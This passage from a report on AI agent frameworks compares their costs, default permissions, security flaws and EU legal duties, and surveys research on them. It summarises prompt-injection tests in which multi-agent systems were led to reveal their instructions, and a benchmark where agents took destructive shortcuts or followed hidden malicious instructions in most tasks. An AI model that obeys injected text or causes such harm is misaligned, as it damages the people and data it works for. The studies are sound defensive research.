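The last call contains 63,000 tokens. But the framework resends the whole history with each call, so the model processes 1.02 million tokens over the run, of which 957,000 are repeats. With prompt caching, model companies store text they have already processed and charge much less to process it again.

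The table uses list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. New tokens cost a little more than ordinary input because the price includes storing them.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 new tokens | $0.63 | $0.32 | $0.008 |
| 957,000 repeated tokens | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.010 |
| 15,000 tokens the model writes | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.008 |
| **Total** | **$1.61** | **$0.81** | **$0.025** |
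| Total without caching | $8.76 | $4.38 | $0.11 |

Tokens bring in far more revenue than hosting. In Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session on Managed Agents without caching, the customer pays 50 cents for tokens and 8 cents for hosting.

Long runs are especially profitable for the seller because later calls include a longer history. If the same task took 60 calls instead of 30, the bill for Opus 5.5 would rise from $0.81 to $1.96. A model company therefore has a stronger interest in long runs than AutoGPT, which charges for each block.

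There is little sign that this interest has shaped the kits. Caching cuts the Opus bill by more than 80%, and Anthropic's kit applies it automatically. Anthropic also advises developers to use Haiku for simple tasks, at about a thirtieth of the price. Both choices reduce its revenue per run. They presumably pay off because customers run more agents when agents are cheaper, and because developers who don't use Anthropic's kit can switch to a rival's model by changing one adapter.

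If the interest showed anywhere, it would probably be in spending limits.

Anthropic's kit sets no limit by default. A developer who adds a spending cap should leave some headroom, because the kit checks spending against the cap only after each response arrives. Google's ADK stops a run after 500 model calls unless the developer changes the number, according to Google's *Runtime Configuration*. At the prices Google Cloud lists for Gemini 4 Argon from 1 December, a stuck agent whose history kept growing as in the example would cost about $60 before it reached that limit.

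Approval steps cost money here too, although no company charges for them directly. Anthropic charges no server fee while its hosted agents wait for a person, but its standard cache lasts only five minutes. If the clerk takes longer to answer, the customer pays to process the history again. For the four-step invoice run, with the same token counts per step, a late approval adds about 4 cents on Opus 5.5, eight times the half-cent fee LangChain used to charge for a pause. If all 30,000 invoices waited more than five minutes, the firm would pay almost $1,300 extra a month. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, but storing text in it costs more, which cancels most of the saving on a run this short.

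### How strict the defaults are

The kits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ most in what an agent can do before the developer changes anything.

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools at the start | None for a basic agent; files and a shell for a "sandbox agent" | Files, a shell and web search | Only those the developer lists |
| Approval | Off until the developer turns it on for a tool | On for most actions that change something | Off until the developer turns it on for a tool |
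| Where code runs | The developer's machine, a Docker container or an outside provider | The application's own folder | Depends on the tool; one requires a sandbox in Google Cloud |
| Limit | A maximum number of turns | None | 500 model calls |
| Record | Traces in OpenAI's dashboard | A transcript on disk and the cost of each run | Traces in a local web page for developers |

Microsoft's and Amazon's kits resemble Google's in that the developer supplies the tools and decides which of them need a person's consent.

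Anthropic's kit, the Claude Agent SDK, refuses tool calls that need approval and haven't received it, which is the strictest default of any framework covered so far. Reading files in the working folder needs no approval, but a payment tool would. Anthropic's default is probably stricter because the SDK runs the same program as Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and so comes with a shell and can edit files. A basic OpenAI or Google agent can do nothing until a developer gives it a tool, and LangChain leaves approval off for the same reason. Wealth doesn't explain the difference between the three companies' defaults, since Google and OpenAI are also rich.

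Other defaults resemble the ones that cause trouble in LangChain. When one application runs several Claude agents at once, Anthropic's kit starts them all in the same folder unless the developer specifies separate ones. If the invoice firm served two clients this way, one client's agent could read the other client's files.

OpenAI's use of the word "sandbox" can also mislead. A sandbox agent gets file and shell tools by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends starting with a "Unix-local" sandbox, and the sample code in the April announcement uses one. But OpenAI explains elsewhere that this type runs in a workspace on the developer's own machine, and that Docker and hosted sandboxes isolate the agent more strongly. A beginner who copies the sample may think the clerk's saved passwords are out of the agent's reach when they aren't. OpenAI could have used Docker in the sample by changing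 a few lines. Docker is free, though developers would have had to install one more program.

### What the security staff add

The clearest benefit of a rich sponsor is in the details of the controls. Anthropic evidently designed its kit with the mistakes of tired or hurried developers in mind. The kit checks bans before permissions however the developer arranged them, whereas LangChain's file rules depend on their order. A ban also holds in the most permissive mode, which approves almost everything else. On Linux and macOS, the kit won't start in that mode with administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox around it.

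The controls still have gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that a rule against writing to a folder won't stop a script the agent runs from opening the files itself. A developer can also disable an approval check by accident. If the invoice firm writes a function that asks the clerk about large payments but also lists the payment tool as pre-approved, the kit never calls the function. The TypeScript edition warns the developer when it detects this.

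OpenAI's kit has a similar trap in its "guardrails", the automatic checks on what enters and leaves an agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the last. If the firm used one agent to read invoices, a second to pay them and a third to write to suppliers, neither kind of check would cover the paying agent. OpenAI advises developers to put the check on the payment tool itself.

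The free kit leaves out some of the sponsor's best protection. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that examines risky actions before they run. Applications built with the Agents SDK don't get it, and OpenAI tells their developers to add their own, though it has published the reviewer's policy for them to copy. Anthropic is more generous and lets developers choose a mode in which a second model reviews shell commands and network requests, if their model and provider support it.

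The most valuable safeguard may be a model's resistance to prompt injection, which doesn't depend on the kit. A LangChain agent that uses Opus 5.5 has the same trained resistance as one built with Anthropic's SDK. Anthropic's spending on safety training therefore helps users of rival frameworks almost as much as users of its own, so it is little reason to choose a framework by its sponsor.

### Flaws in the kits

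Large security teams haven't kept basic mistakes out of these kits. Google's ADK had a flaw, CVE-2026-4810, that let a stranger run code on the server without logging in. ProjectDiscovery's *Reversing CVE-2026-4810* (2026) describes it as a missing login check combined with a way to inject code, and lists versions 1.7.0 through 1.28.1 as affected. Langflow's worst flaws combined the same two problems, though Google has far more security engineers than Langflow had when Horizon3 was trying to reach someone there about its report.

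The flaw also affected copies of the kit on Cloud Run and GKE, two Google services where customers run their own programs. Customers who paid Google for a server still had to install the new version and redeploy their application themselves, because the kit is part of that application. By contrast, n8n could repair its hosted customers' servers itself because it ran the whole program. In April, ProjectDiscovery, a security company, set out to reconstruct the flaw using only the public register and Google's list of changes. An attacker can do the same, so developers have little time to update.

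Microsoft had a comparable problem in early 2026 with Semantic Kernel, one of its older frameworks. CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python edition's in-memory search store, could let an attacker run code. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.39.4.

Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-59536, a flaw that let Claude Code run code from an untrusted folder before the user had agreed to trust it. Most copies of Claude Code update themselves, so their users got the fix without doing anything. But the SDK bundles its own copy of Claude Code, so applications built on it probably get such fixes only when their developers install a newer SDK. A rich sponsor can quickly write a fix for its free kit, but it relies on outside developers to install the fix, as LangChain does.

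### When the sponsor changes its mind

Microsoft had two agent frameworks until 2026. Semantic Kernel was the stable one for large businesses, and AutoGen was for experiments, particularly with several agents working together. Agent Framework combines them. When it reached the release-candidate stage, the last before a finished version, Microsoft (2026) told Semantic Kernel users on 19 February that it was time to move their projects to it and send feedback. Version 1.0 was out by late April.

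*Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0* reports that both old frameworks are in maintenance mode, which means that Microsoft still fixes bugs and security flaws but puts new features into the successor. Microsoft also published a detailed migration guide for each.

Suppose the invoice firm had built its agent on AutoGen. If it stays, it keeps working code and still gets security fixes, but it will probably miss any new kind of protection, and fewer people will look for flaws in the old code as other users leave. If it moves, it has to rewrite and retest the agent just to stay current. The approval step needs the most careful testing, because an agent that lost this step in the rewrite would still seem to work perfectly.

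The open-source licence gives users a third option, which is to move to a version that other developers maintain. Some of AutoGen's original creators had already left to continue it as a separate project, AG2, in late 2024. If Anthropic dropped the Claude Agent SDK, its users could not count on having this option, because the kit's commercial terms don't give outsiders the same freedom to continue it.

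Microsoft's money made the change safer, since a small company might have just stopped work on the old code. But it also made the change easier. Microsoft earns nothing directly from Agent Framework and earned nothing directly from its predecessors, so it had no subscriptions to lose by asking their users to start again. LangChain would find it harder to retire LangGraph because its paying customers' agents depend on it.

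### Neutral frameworks and single suppliers

OpenAI argues that neutral frameworks, which are written to work with every model, can't make full use of the best ones, and that agents are more reliable when the loop matches the way a model was trained to work. This is plausible for details such as how a model edits files. But the argument also serves OpenAI's commercial interest, since it sells one family of models, and its announcement supports the argument with a customer's testimonial but no measurements.

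LangChain argues the opposite, that a firm building on a neutral framework can switch to a better or cheaper model without rewriting its agent. Prices can change suddenly. Until 30 November, Google gave customers half of their spending on Gemini 4 Argon back as credits, and the effective price doubled when the offer ended. The trend has still favoured buyers. Claude Opus 4.1 still costs $15 per million input tokens, while the newer and better Opus 5.5 costs $4.

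Being able to switch models also matters for safety. In the prompt-injection contest described earlier, attacks on the weakest model succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the strongest. A firm tied to the weakest model would have had to wait for its supplier to improve it. But a neutral framework also lets a firm switch to a weaker model to save money, which could make its agent much easier to attack without any change to the firm's own code.

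LangChain also has a commercial interest in neutrality, because developers who are satisfied with OpenAI's own trace dashboard may never become LangSmith customers. But LangChain is not wholly independent of the model companies, since a fund owned by Google's parent has invested in it.

The companies give customers the most choice in products that the companies themselves don't depend on selling. Microsoft earns money from cloud services whichever model the customer picks, so its framework supports Claude and Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI's kit favours OpenAI's models but works with seven outside sandbox providers. A firm can start checking a free kit for lock-in by looking at what the kit's maker charges for.

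### Who controls MCP

The Model Context Protocol gives kits a shared way to connect to tools, so developers can change kits without replacing every connector. But for its first year, a single model company, Anthropic, owned the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Bloomberg also back it.

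The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, new members and new projects, but MCP's own maintainers decide what goes into the standard, so the members' money does not directly buy control of the protocol. Anthropic can therefore no longer change the licence or close the standard to a competitor. But many of the people with time to work on the standard still work for the member companies, so those companies will probably keep a good deal of influence.

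The arrangement protects users better against one company's self-interest than against an interest the companies share. All five kit makers gain when agents have more tools, because more tools lead to more runs, and none of them gains much from checks that slow the publication of new servers. The foundation looks after the standard but does not vet the thousands of servers that use it, so a firm that connects its invoice agent to a stranger's accounting server still has to decide whether to trust the stranger.

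## European law: duties that depend on whether a framework is sold

IBM kept Langflow's automatic login for well over a year, and LangChain still lets an agent that is assigned a root folder read files outside it by default. Three EU laws limit, or soon will limit, such choices by some framework makers. All three treat free software more leniently, on the principle that whoever profits from software should answer for its safety. The principle is hard to apply to agent frameworks, because most are free and their makers earn money from something else.

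| Law | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sets security duties for makers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
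| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makes suppliers of tools and components help the makers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, on the dates the European Commission proposed in November 2025 |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, as agent frameworks do. Most of the duties fall on the "manufacturer", the person or company that markets a product under its own name.

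From December 2027 a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks and account for them in its design. It must deal with flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and keep each security update available for at least ten. Breaking the main requirements can cost €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by noze, which sells compliance tools.

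Annex I of the Act requires products to have secure default settings. It also requires manufacturers to supply security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Langflow's automatic login would almost certainly break the first rule, and its October release, which combined critical fixes with other changes, might have broken the second.

It is less clear whether secure default settings for an agent include an approval step. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection seems to fit this definition, so a manufacturer should consider it in the risk assessment. But an agent can also misread an invoice without any attack, and the Act does little for a firm that pays the wrong amount as a result.

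The reporting duty has begun, and noze points out that it also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

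The 24-hour reporting period starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain of the attack. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) notes that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record that moment, so manufacturers need their own evidence of it. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

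A duty to report exploited flaws would have helped Langflow's users more than n8n's. CISA listed some exploited Langflow flaws months late. Manufacturers don't have to report flaws that attackers have not used, and nobody had reported an attack through n8n's Ni8mare flaw while the company kept quiet about it.

The Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not hosted services, which run remotely, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It does cover remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the database behind a phone app, if the same manufacturer is responsible for both.

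### When free software counts as commercial

The Act applies only to products that someone supplies "in the course of a commercial activity". Charging a price is the obvious sign, but a free product can also qualify. The European Union lists several other signs in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose:

- charging more for technical support than it costs to provide
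- offering a software platform through which the maker earns money from other services
- requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility
- accepting donations that exceed costs, if the maker intends to make a profit

Open-source software is exempt if its maker does not earn money from it in any of these ways. Who paid for the development doesn't affect the exemption, so a volunteer's framework doesn't become a commercial product because a bank sponsors it. A non-profit organisation's software is also exempt if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims.

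Software qualifies for this exemption only if it has an open-source licence and its code is public. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (draft, March 2026) excludes programs whose code goes only to paying customers.

The Commission adopted a final version on 27 July. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that regulators are likely to follow it.

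Both versions treat a free edition and a paid edition of the same program as separate products. The company counts as the manufacturer of the paid edition but has much lighter duties for the free one, even if the code is almost identical. Free users should still benefit, because a company that has fixed a flaw for its customers has little reason to leave it in the free edition.

### The open-source software steward

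These lighter duties apply to the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, and keeps it viable, without supplying it commercially itself. It can be a foundation or an ordinary company, but not an individual.

A steward must have a written security policy, co-operate with the authorities and report certain problems. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, the policy must "foster the development of a secure product", which is a much weaker duty than supplying one. A steward could have a sensible policy and still release a program with an unsafe default. The European Commission confirms that authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking the Act.

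A steward's reporting duties depend on its role. According to the Commission's draft, a steward that only manages a project's brand or organises events has no duty to report attacks. One that runs the project's servers must report serious security incidents affecting them, and one that also supplies engineers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

It isn't clear whether stewards had to start reporting in September 2026. The reporting duties in Article 14 apply from that month, but a steward's duties come from Article 24, which seems to apply only from December 2027.

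### Liability for defective software

Authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people seek compensation. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

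The directive treats software as a product however the maker supplies it, including as a download or a hosted service, but treats "mere source code" as information, according to its text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, a legal database. Agent frameworks could be hard to classify under this rule, since a Python library usually reaches developers as source code that their computers run directly. A court would probably regard a working library as software, though the wording is open to dispute.

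Open-source software is exempt from the EU's product liability rules if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that the exemption is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. According to Cyber Laws, a legal blog, a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects, even if a volunteer wrote the faulty code.

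The invoice firm couldn't claim compensation under the directive if its agent paid the wrong account. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes rules for damage to natural persons, not firms. Even a private person couldn't claim for a purely financial loss. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction of personal data, so someone whose agent permanently deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

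A manufacturer can also be liable if a missing security update leads to damage of this kind. The Cyber Resilience Act's five-year support duty therefore matters to courts as well as regulators.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source tools

Article 25(4) of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The invoice agent is not one of them, but a recruitment firm could use the same framework to build an agent that ranks CVs. The firm would have to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, which is difficult without help from the companies that supplied the system's parts.

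The article therefore requires the maker of a high-risk system and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. For a framework, this might include known ways approval can fail, or access to test a new version before release.

Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the law as amended by July 2026, keeps this exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 89* still encourages these suppliers to publish good documentation.

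The article's exemption doesn't depend on whether the supplier earns money, so a company's open-source library appears to be exempt. But under recital 103 of the same Act, the open-source exceptions would not cover components that their makers monetise, including through paid support or a software platform. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so it is uncertain here too whether a free library with a paid platform is exempt.

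The *EU Digital Package Handbook* (2025) describes the Commission's proposal to delay the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### The same flaw in four frameworks

Suppose that by early 2029 all these rules apply, and four invented makers each have a framework that logs in every visitor with full rights by default, as Langflow did. Attackers are exploiting this flaw in all four frameworks.

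| Maker | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid volunteer | No duties | Not liable | Exempt |
| Non-profit foundation with its own engineers | Steward | Probably not liable | Exempt |
| Company with a free open-source library and paid hosted monitoring | Library unsettled; monitoring probably outside the Act | Library unsettled; monitoring covered | Library unsettled; monitoring needs an agreement |
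| Company with a source-available platform, free to self-host | Very probably the manufacturer of the self-hosted version; hosted version probably outside the Act | Both versions covered | Agreement needed |

The volunteer could legally leave the flaw in place. Under the Commission's draft, this is true even if the volunteer links to a donation page or charges for support to cover reasonable living expenses. But a company that sells a product containing the volunteer's framework must check the framework first, for example by looking at its update history and its entries in public registers of flaws. If the company finds a flaw, it must fix it in its own product, tell the volunteer and share any fix it has written. Sharing fixes could help volunteers, who often receive reports of flaws without them.

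The foundation has to report the attacks because it employs engineers. OpenClaw's foundation would probably have the same duty, if its agent counts as intended for commercial use. But the foundation has no duty to ship secure default settings, so the automatic login itself might not break the law.

The company with the library is the hardest case, and LangChain's business with LangSmith resembles it. The Commission's draft gives examples that support opposite answers. A free VPN app counts as commercial if users can pay for extra servers through it, but a free command-line tool does not, even if its maker sells separate training and installation help. Monitoring is an optional extra, like the training, but like the VPN's servers, it is also a paid service that receives data from the free software.

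The draft also describes a company that sells an operating system and publishes free libraries for its users. It treats the company as only a steward of the libraries, which suggests that promoting another product isn't enough to make free code commercial. But according to Orrick's summary, the final guidance exempts software whose users can separately buy "support or other professional services", such as consultancy and training. Hosted monitoring is neither support nor a professional service, so the final version may be less favourable than the draft to a company that sells it.

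A sensible test would be whether the library depends on the paid service or steers users towards it. A library is more like the command-line tool if it works fully without monitoring and can send traces to any vendor, and more like the VPN app if it sends traces to its maker's paid service by default. The test would also apply to OpenAI's free kit, which uses the company's paid models by default.

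The unsafe default is illegal if the company counts as the framework's manufacturer, but not if it counts as its steward. A manufacturer would have to ship secure settings and could face a large fine for failing to do so, while a steward would mainly have to report the attacks. The company would certainly be the manufacturer of any paid edition of its monitoring platform that customers install on their own servers.

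The company with the source-available platform has a weaker case. A licence such as PolyForm Shield forbids competing uses, so the platform isn't open source under the Act and the company can't be its steward. Offering free downloads doesn't help much either, because the Act covers free products that a business supplies commercially. Even if the company earns nothing directly from the self-hosted version, that version attracts customers for the hosted one.

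Oddly, the Cyber Resilience Act protects people who host the platform themselves for free, but may not protect customers who pay for hosting. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, but a company with 30 employees might be too small. Its hosted customers would then depend mainly on their contract. They may still be safer in practice, as n8n's hosted customers were during Ni8mare.

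### Should the makers who profit pay?

Open-source groups objected that the original proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act would have a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to the encyclopaedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. Unpaid volunteers have little to fear from the final Act, but the objection is still partly valid for companies. A company that might count as a manufacturer under the Act because it sells monitoring could make its library closed-source, restrict who gets the code or spend less on it, any of which would hurt free users.

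Compliance would burden small companies most. If it took two full-time employees, they would make up less than 0.5% of LangChain's staff but 13% of a 15-person company's. Uncertainty adds to the cost, because a cautious company may prepare for the full duties even if a court would later decide it was only a steward.

But unsafe software already costs money, and its users currently bear that cost. The invoice firm can't audit a framework, whereas the framework's maker knows the code and can spread the cost of security over thousands of customers. Companies that only sponsor open code don't become responsible for it under the Act, so the law gives them no reason to stop sponsoring it.

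This reply is convincing for a company with a large business built around its framework, but weaker for a small one that earns a little from hosting. A maker's income is also a poor guide to which duties it can afford. Five years of support and formal documentation are expensive, while requiring a password on a public server costs very little. The EU could require secure default settings from every organisation that employs a framework's developers, including stewards, and impose the expensive duties only on those that sell the framework.

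The United States has no general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. American makers can often disclaim responsibility in a licence, while EU product liability rules don't let a manufacturer use a contract to avoid compensating an injured person. US courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot proceed. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable for careless security while sparing the open-source developers whose code they use, but Congress did not pass such a law. CISA's deadline for installing n8n's fix applied to federal agencies, not n8n. American companies that supply software commercially in the EU must still follow EU rules there.

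## Studies and incidents that cover many frameworks at once

The cases so far can't show how much of an agent's danger comes from its framework, because each involves a different product with its own users and attackers. Researchers have tried to find out by collecting flaws from many frameworks and by building the same application in more than one.

### Familiar mistakes

In LLMSmith, an early study from 2023, researchers found 13 flaws in six frameworks, including 12 that allowed remote code execution, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023). They also tested 51 applications and found flaws in 17. In 16 of those, an attacker could use prompt injection to run code on the application's server. These counts describe an early generation of software, from the time of LangChain's unsafe calculator component.

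*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. It found no new kind of programming mistake. The most common mistake was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (the mistake behind LangGrinch), with 22 each. Programmers knew how to prevent all three long before agents existed, so ordinary code review should catch many of the flaws in agent frameworks.

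Attackers often reach the mistake by a new route. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. They linked 44 to third-party components and similar supply-chain risks, 20 to giving the model too much power, and 18 to prompt injection. Many advisories combined several risks. For example, an attacker's text might influence the arguments of a tool call, and the software might then put those arguments into a command without checking them.

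GitHub doesn't record whether a flaw involves a language model, so the researchers had to review 133 packages themselves. Its records also cover only flaws that someone has found and disclosed. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them.

Add-ons have similar problems. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two marketplaces. This is a broader measure than the counts of malicious OpenClaw skills.

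Ordinary bugs can weaken safety too. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, studied 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI (a framework for teams of agents) and SmolAgents (whose agents act by writing code). More than half of the bugs caused an error message or a crash, which a developer would notice. Others are more worrying because the agent keeps working. In 14 cases the framework silently ignored a user's setting, and in 12 it produced an incomplete or incorrect trace. One of the ignored settings only controlled how many graphics processors to use, but if a framework ignored the invoice firm's approval setting in the same way, the clerk would stop getting approval requests.

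The five frameworks had a similar mix of bugs. The similarity of their causes ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. This measure compares proportions, so two frameworks could score 1 even if one had ten times as many bugs as the other. Only 44% of the fixes came with a test, so the other bugs are more likely to return unnoticed.

### One application in several frameworks

In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen. One agent dealt with customers, another read financial news and a third managed share portfolios. The team tried nine attacks on both versions, such as reading another customer's data. It concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, poor configuration and unsafe tools.

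The experiment could not have found every danger that a framework adds, because both versions used the same instructions, models and tools. A developer who accepts each framework's own tools and default settings may get quite different agents. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for agents, so it benefits commercially from a finding that every framework needs protection, but it published its code so that others could check the result.

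Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, used a similar design and found a large difference. They built a university information system with seven agents in both frameworks, then tried 13 attacks with each of five models. Their detailed results give the number of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
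| GPT-4o | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Nova Pro | 5 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Grok 2 | 5 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| **Total** | **31 of 65** | **45 of 65** |

Every model did worse in CrewAI, but Nova Pro and Grok 2 account for ten of the 14 extra successful attacks. Nguyen and Husain suspect that the difference comes from how agents pass on work. In their AutoGen version, an agent hands over the whole conversation, so the next agent may recognise an attack. In CrewAI, a central agent assigns tasks and often rewords them, which can remove the suspicious part. This is plausible, but a proper test would change only the handover.

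The totals are also shaky. The researchers ran each attack only once per model and framework, and a second run might have given different results. Seven of the 13 attacks only tried to make agents reveal their roles, instructions or tools, which is much less serious than making a wrong payment. Another attack was a legitimate request for a student's data, though excluding it barely changes the gap. All five models are now well behind the best available.

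A larger experiment found that the framework made almost no difference on average. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in realistic software projects and judged them by what they did to the files and data. Some projects contained hidden malicious instructions. Others had no attacker, but the agent could choose a quick, destructive way to do the job or overlook a warning in the project's notes. On a set of 100 tasks, the average rate of harmful violations was 70.5% with a plain agent loop, 67.8% with LangGraph and 68.0% with Pi, another framework. The researchers built a hazard into every task, so agents doing ordinary work would cause harm far less often.

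*AgentCanary* (2026) describes a test of eight models in OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The average security scores were similar, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3, but changing the framework moved some models' scores by as much as 15 points. No framework was best for every model. *AgentHazard* (2026) also reports substantial differences between frameworks for the same model, and attributes them to built-in instructions, tool handling and permission limits.

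These explanations resolve much of the apparent conflict. Unit 42 gave both of its versions the same instructions and tools, and LangGraph has no tools of its own. Frameworks seem to matter more when they supply the instructions and tools themselves, as a finished agent like OpenClaw does. The invoice firm therefore can't make its agent safe just by choosing a framework with a good average. It should also repeat its security tests whenever it changes the model.

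### What makers disclose and what developers check

Buyers rarely have time to run such experiments, so they depend on what developers publish. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) started *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of agents in use, and found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. The makers of only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Other makers often relied on evaluations of the underlying model, which can't show what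 happens once the model has tools.

Staufer and colleagues found that makers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, detailed traces for ten and some form of sandbox for nine. n8n was one of four products that ran on their own but had no documented way to stop them.

The index leaves out development frameworks such as LangChain because it covers only products that work with little setup. The researchers worked from documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry may mean a safeguard exists but the maker never described it. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments.

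What a company publishes probably depends a good deal on what its customers ask for. Business platforms tend to advertise the data-security certificates that corporate buyers often require, and to leave an agent's safeguards to the customer. The fullest safety reports came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which can afford the testing. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, but it was also one of eight products with a known security incident or concern, so good documentation doesn't prove that a product is safe.

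There is less evidence about what developers do with the controls they have. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests and safeguards were common but often missed parts of the agent's work. For example, the invoice firm might test whether its payment tool sends the right amount, but not whether text in a PDF can trigger a payment. Like the public n8n workflows, these projects may differ from the private ones businesses run.

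Surveys by companies with something to sell call for more caution. McKinsey, which advises businesses on AI, found in 2025 that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues cite this figure but warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The figure also does not show how many of those companies require approval or read their agents' traces.

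### The poisoned LiteLLM releases

In March 2026 an attack on LiteLLM, a component shared by many agent frameworks, exposed those frameworks' users. LiteLLM is a model gateway, a free package that lets a program use hundreds of language models through one interface. BerriAI, the company behind it, also offers a hosted version and appears to earn money from business customers. Programs that use a gateway often hold API keys for several model companies, which makes them attractive to thieves.

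On 24 March attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which most Python developers install packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to an attack five days earlier on Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release system used. The compromised scanner exposed a PyPI publishing token, and the attackers used it to upload their versions directly. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer reading that code would have found nothing wrong.

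The poisoned versions stole passwords and cloud keys. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, says the project owner's account closed a public warning on GitHub and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. The attackers had very likely taken over that account.

Accounts differ on how long people could download the poisoned versions. The main accounts are LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and an alert from NHS Digital (2026), part of England's health service.

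| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| NHS Digital | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because it runs the library and removed the packages. It says the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, after the two shorter periods would have ended. As with LangChain's downloads, the number of people affected was probably much lower than the download count.

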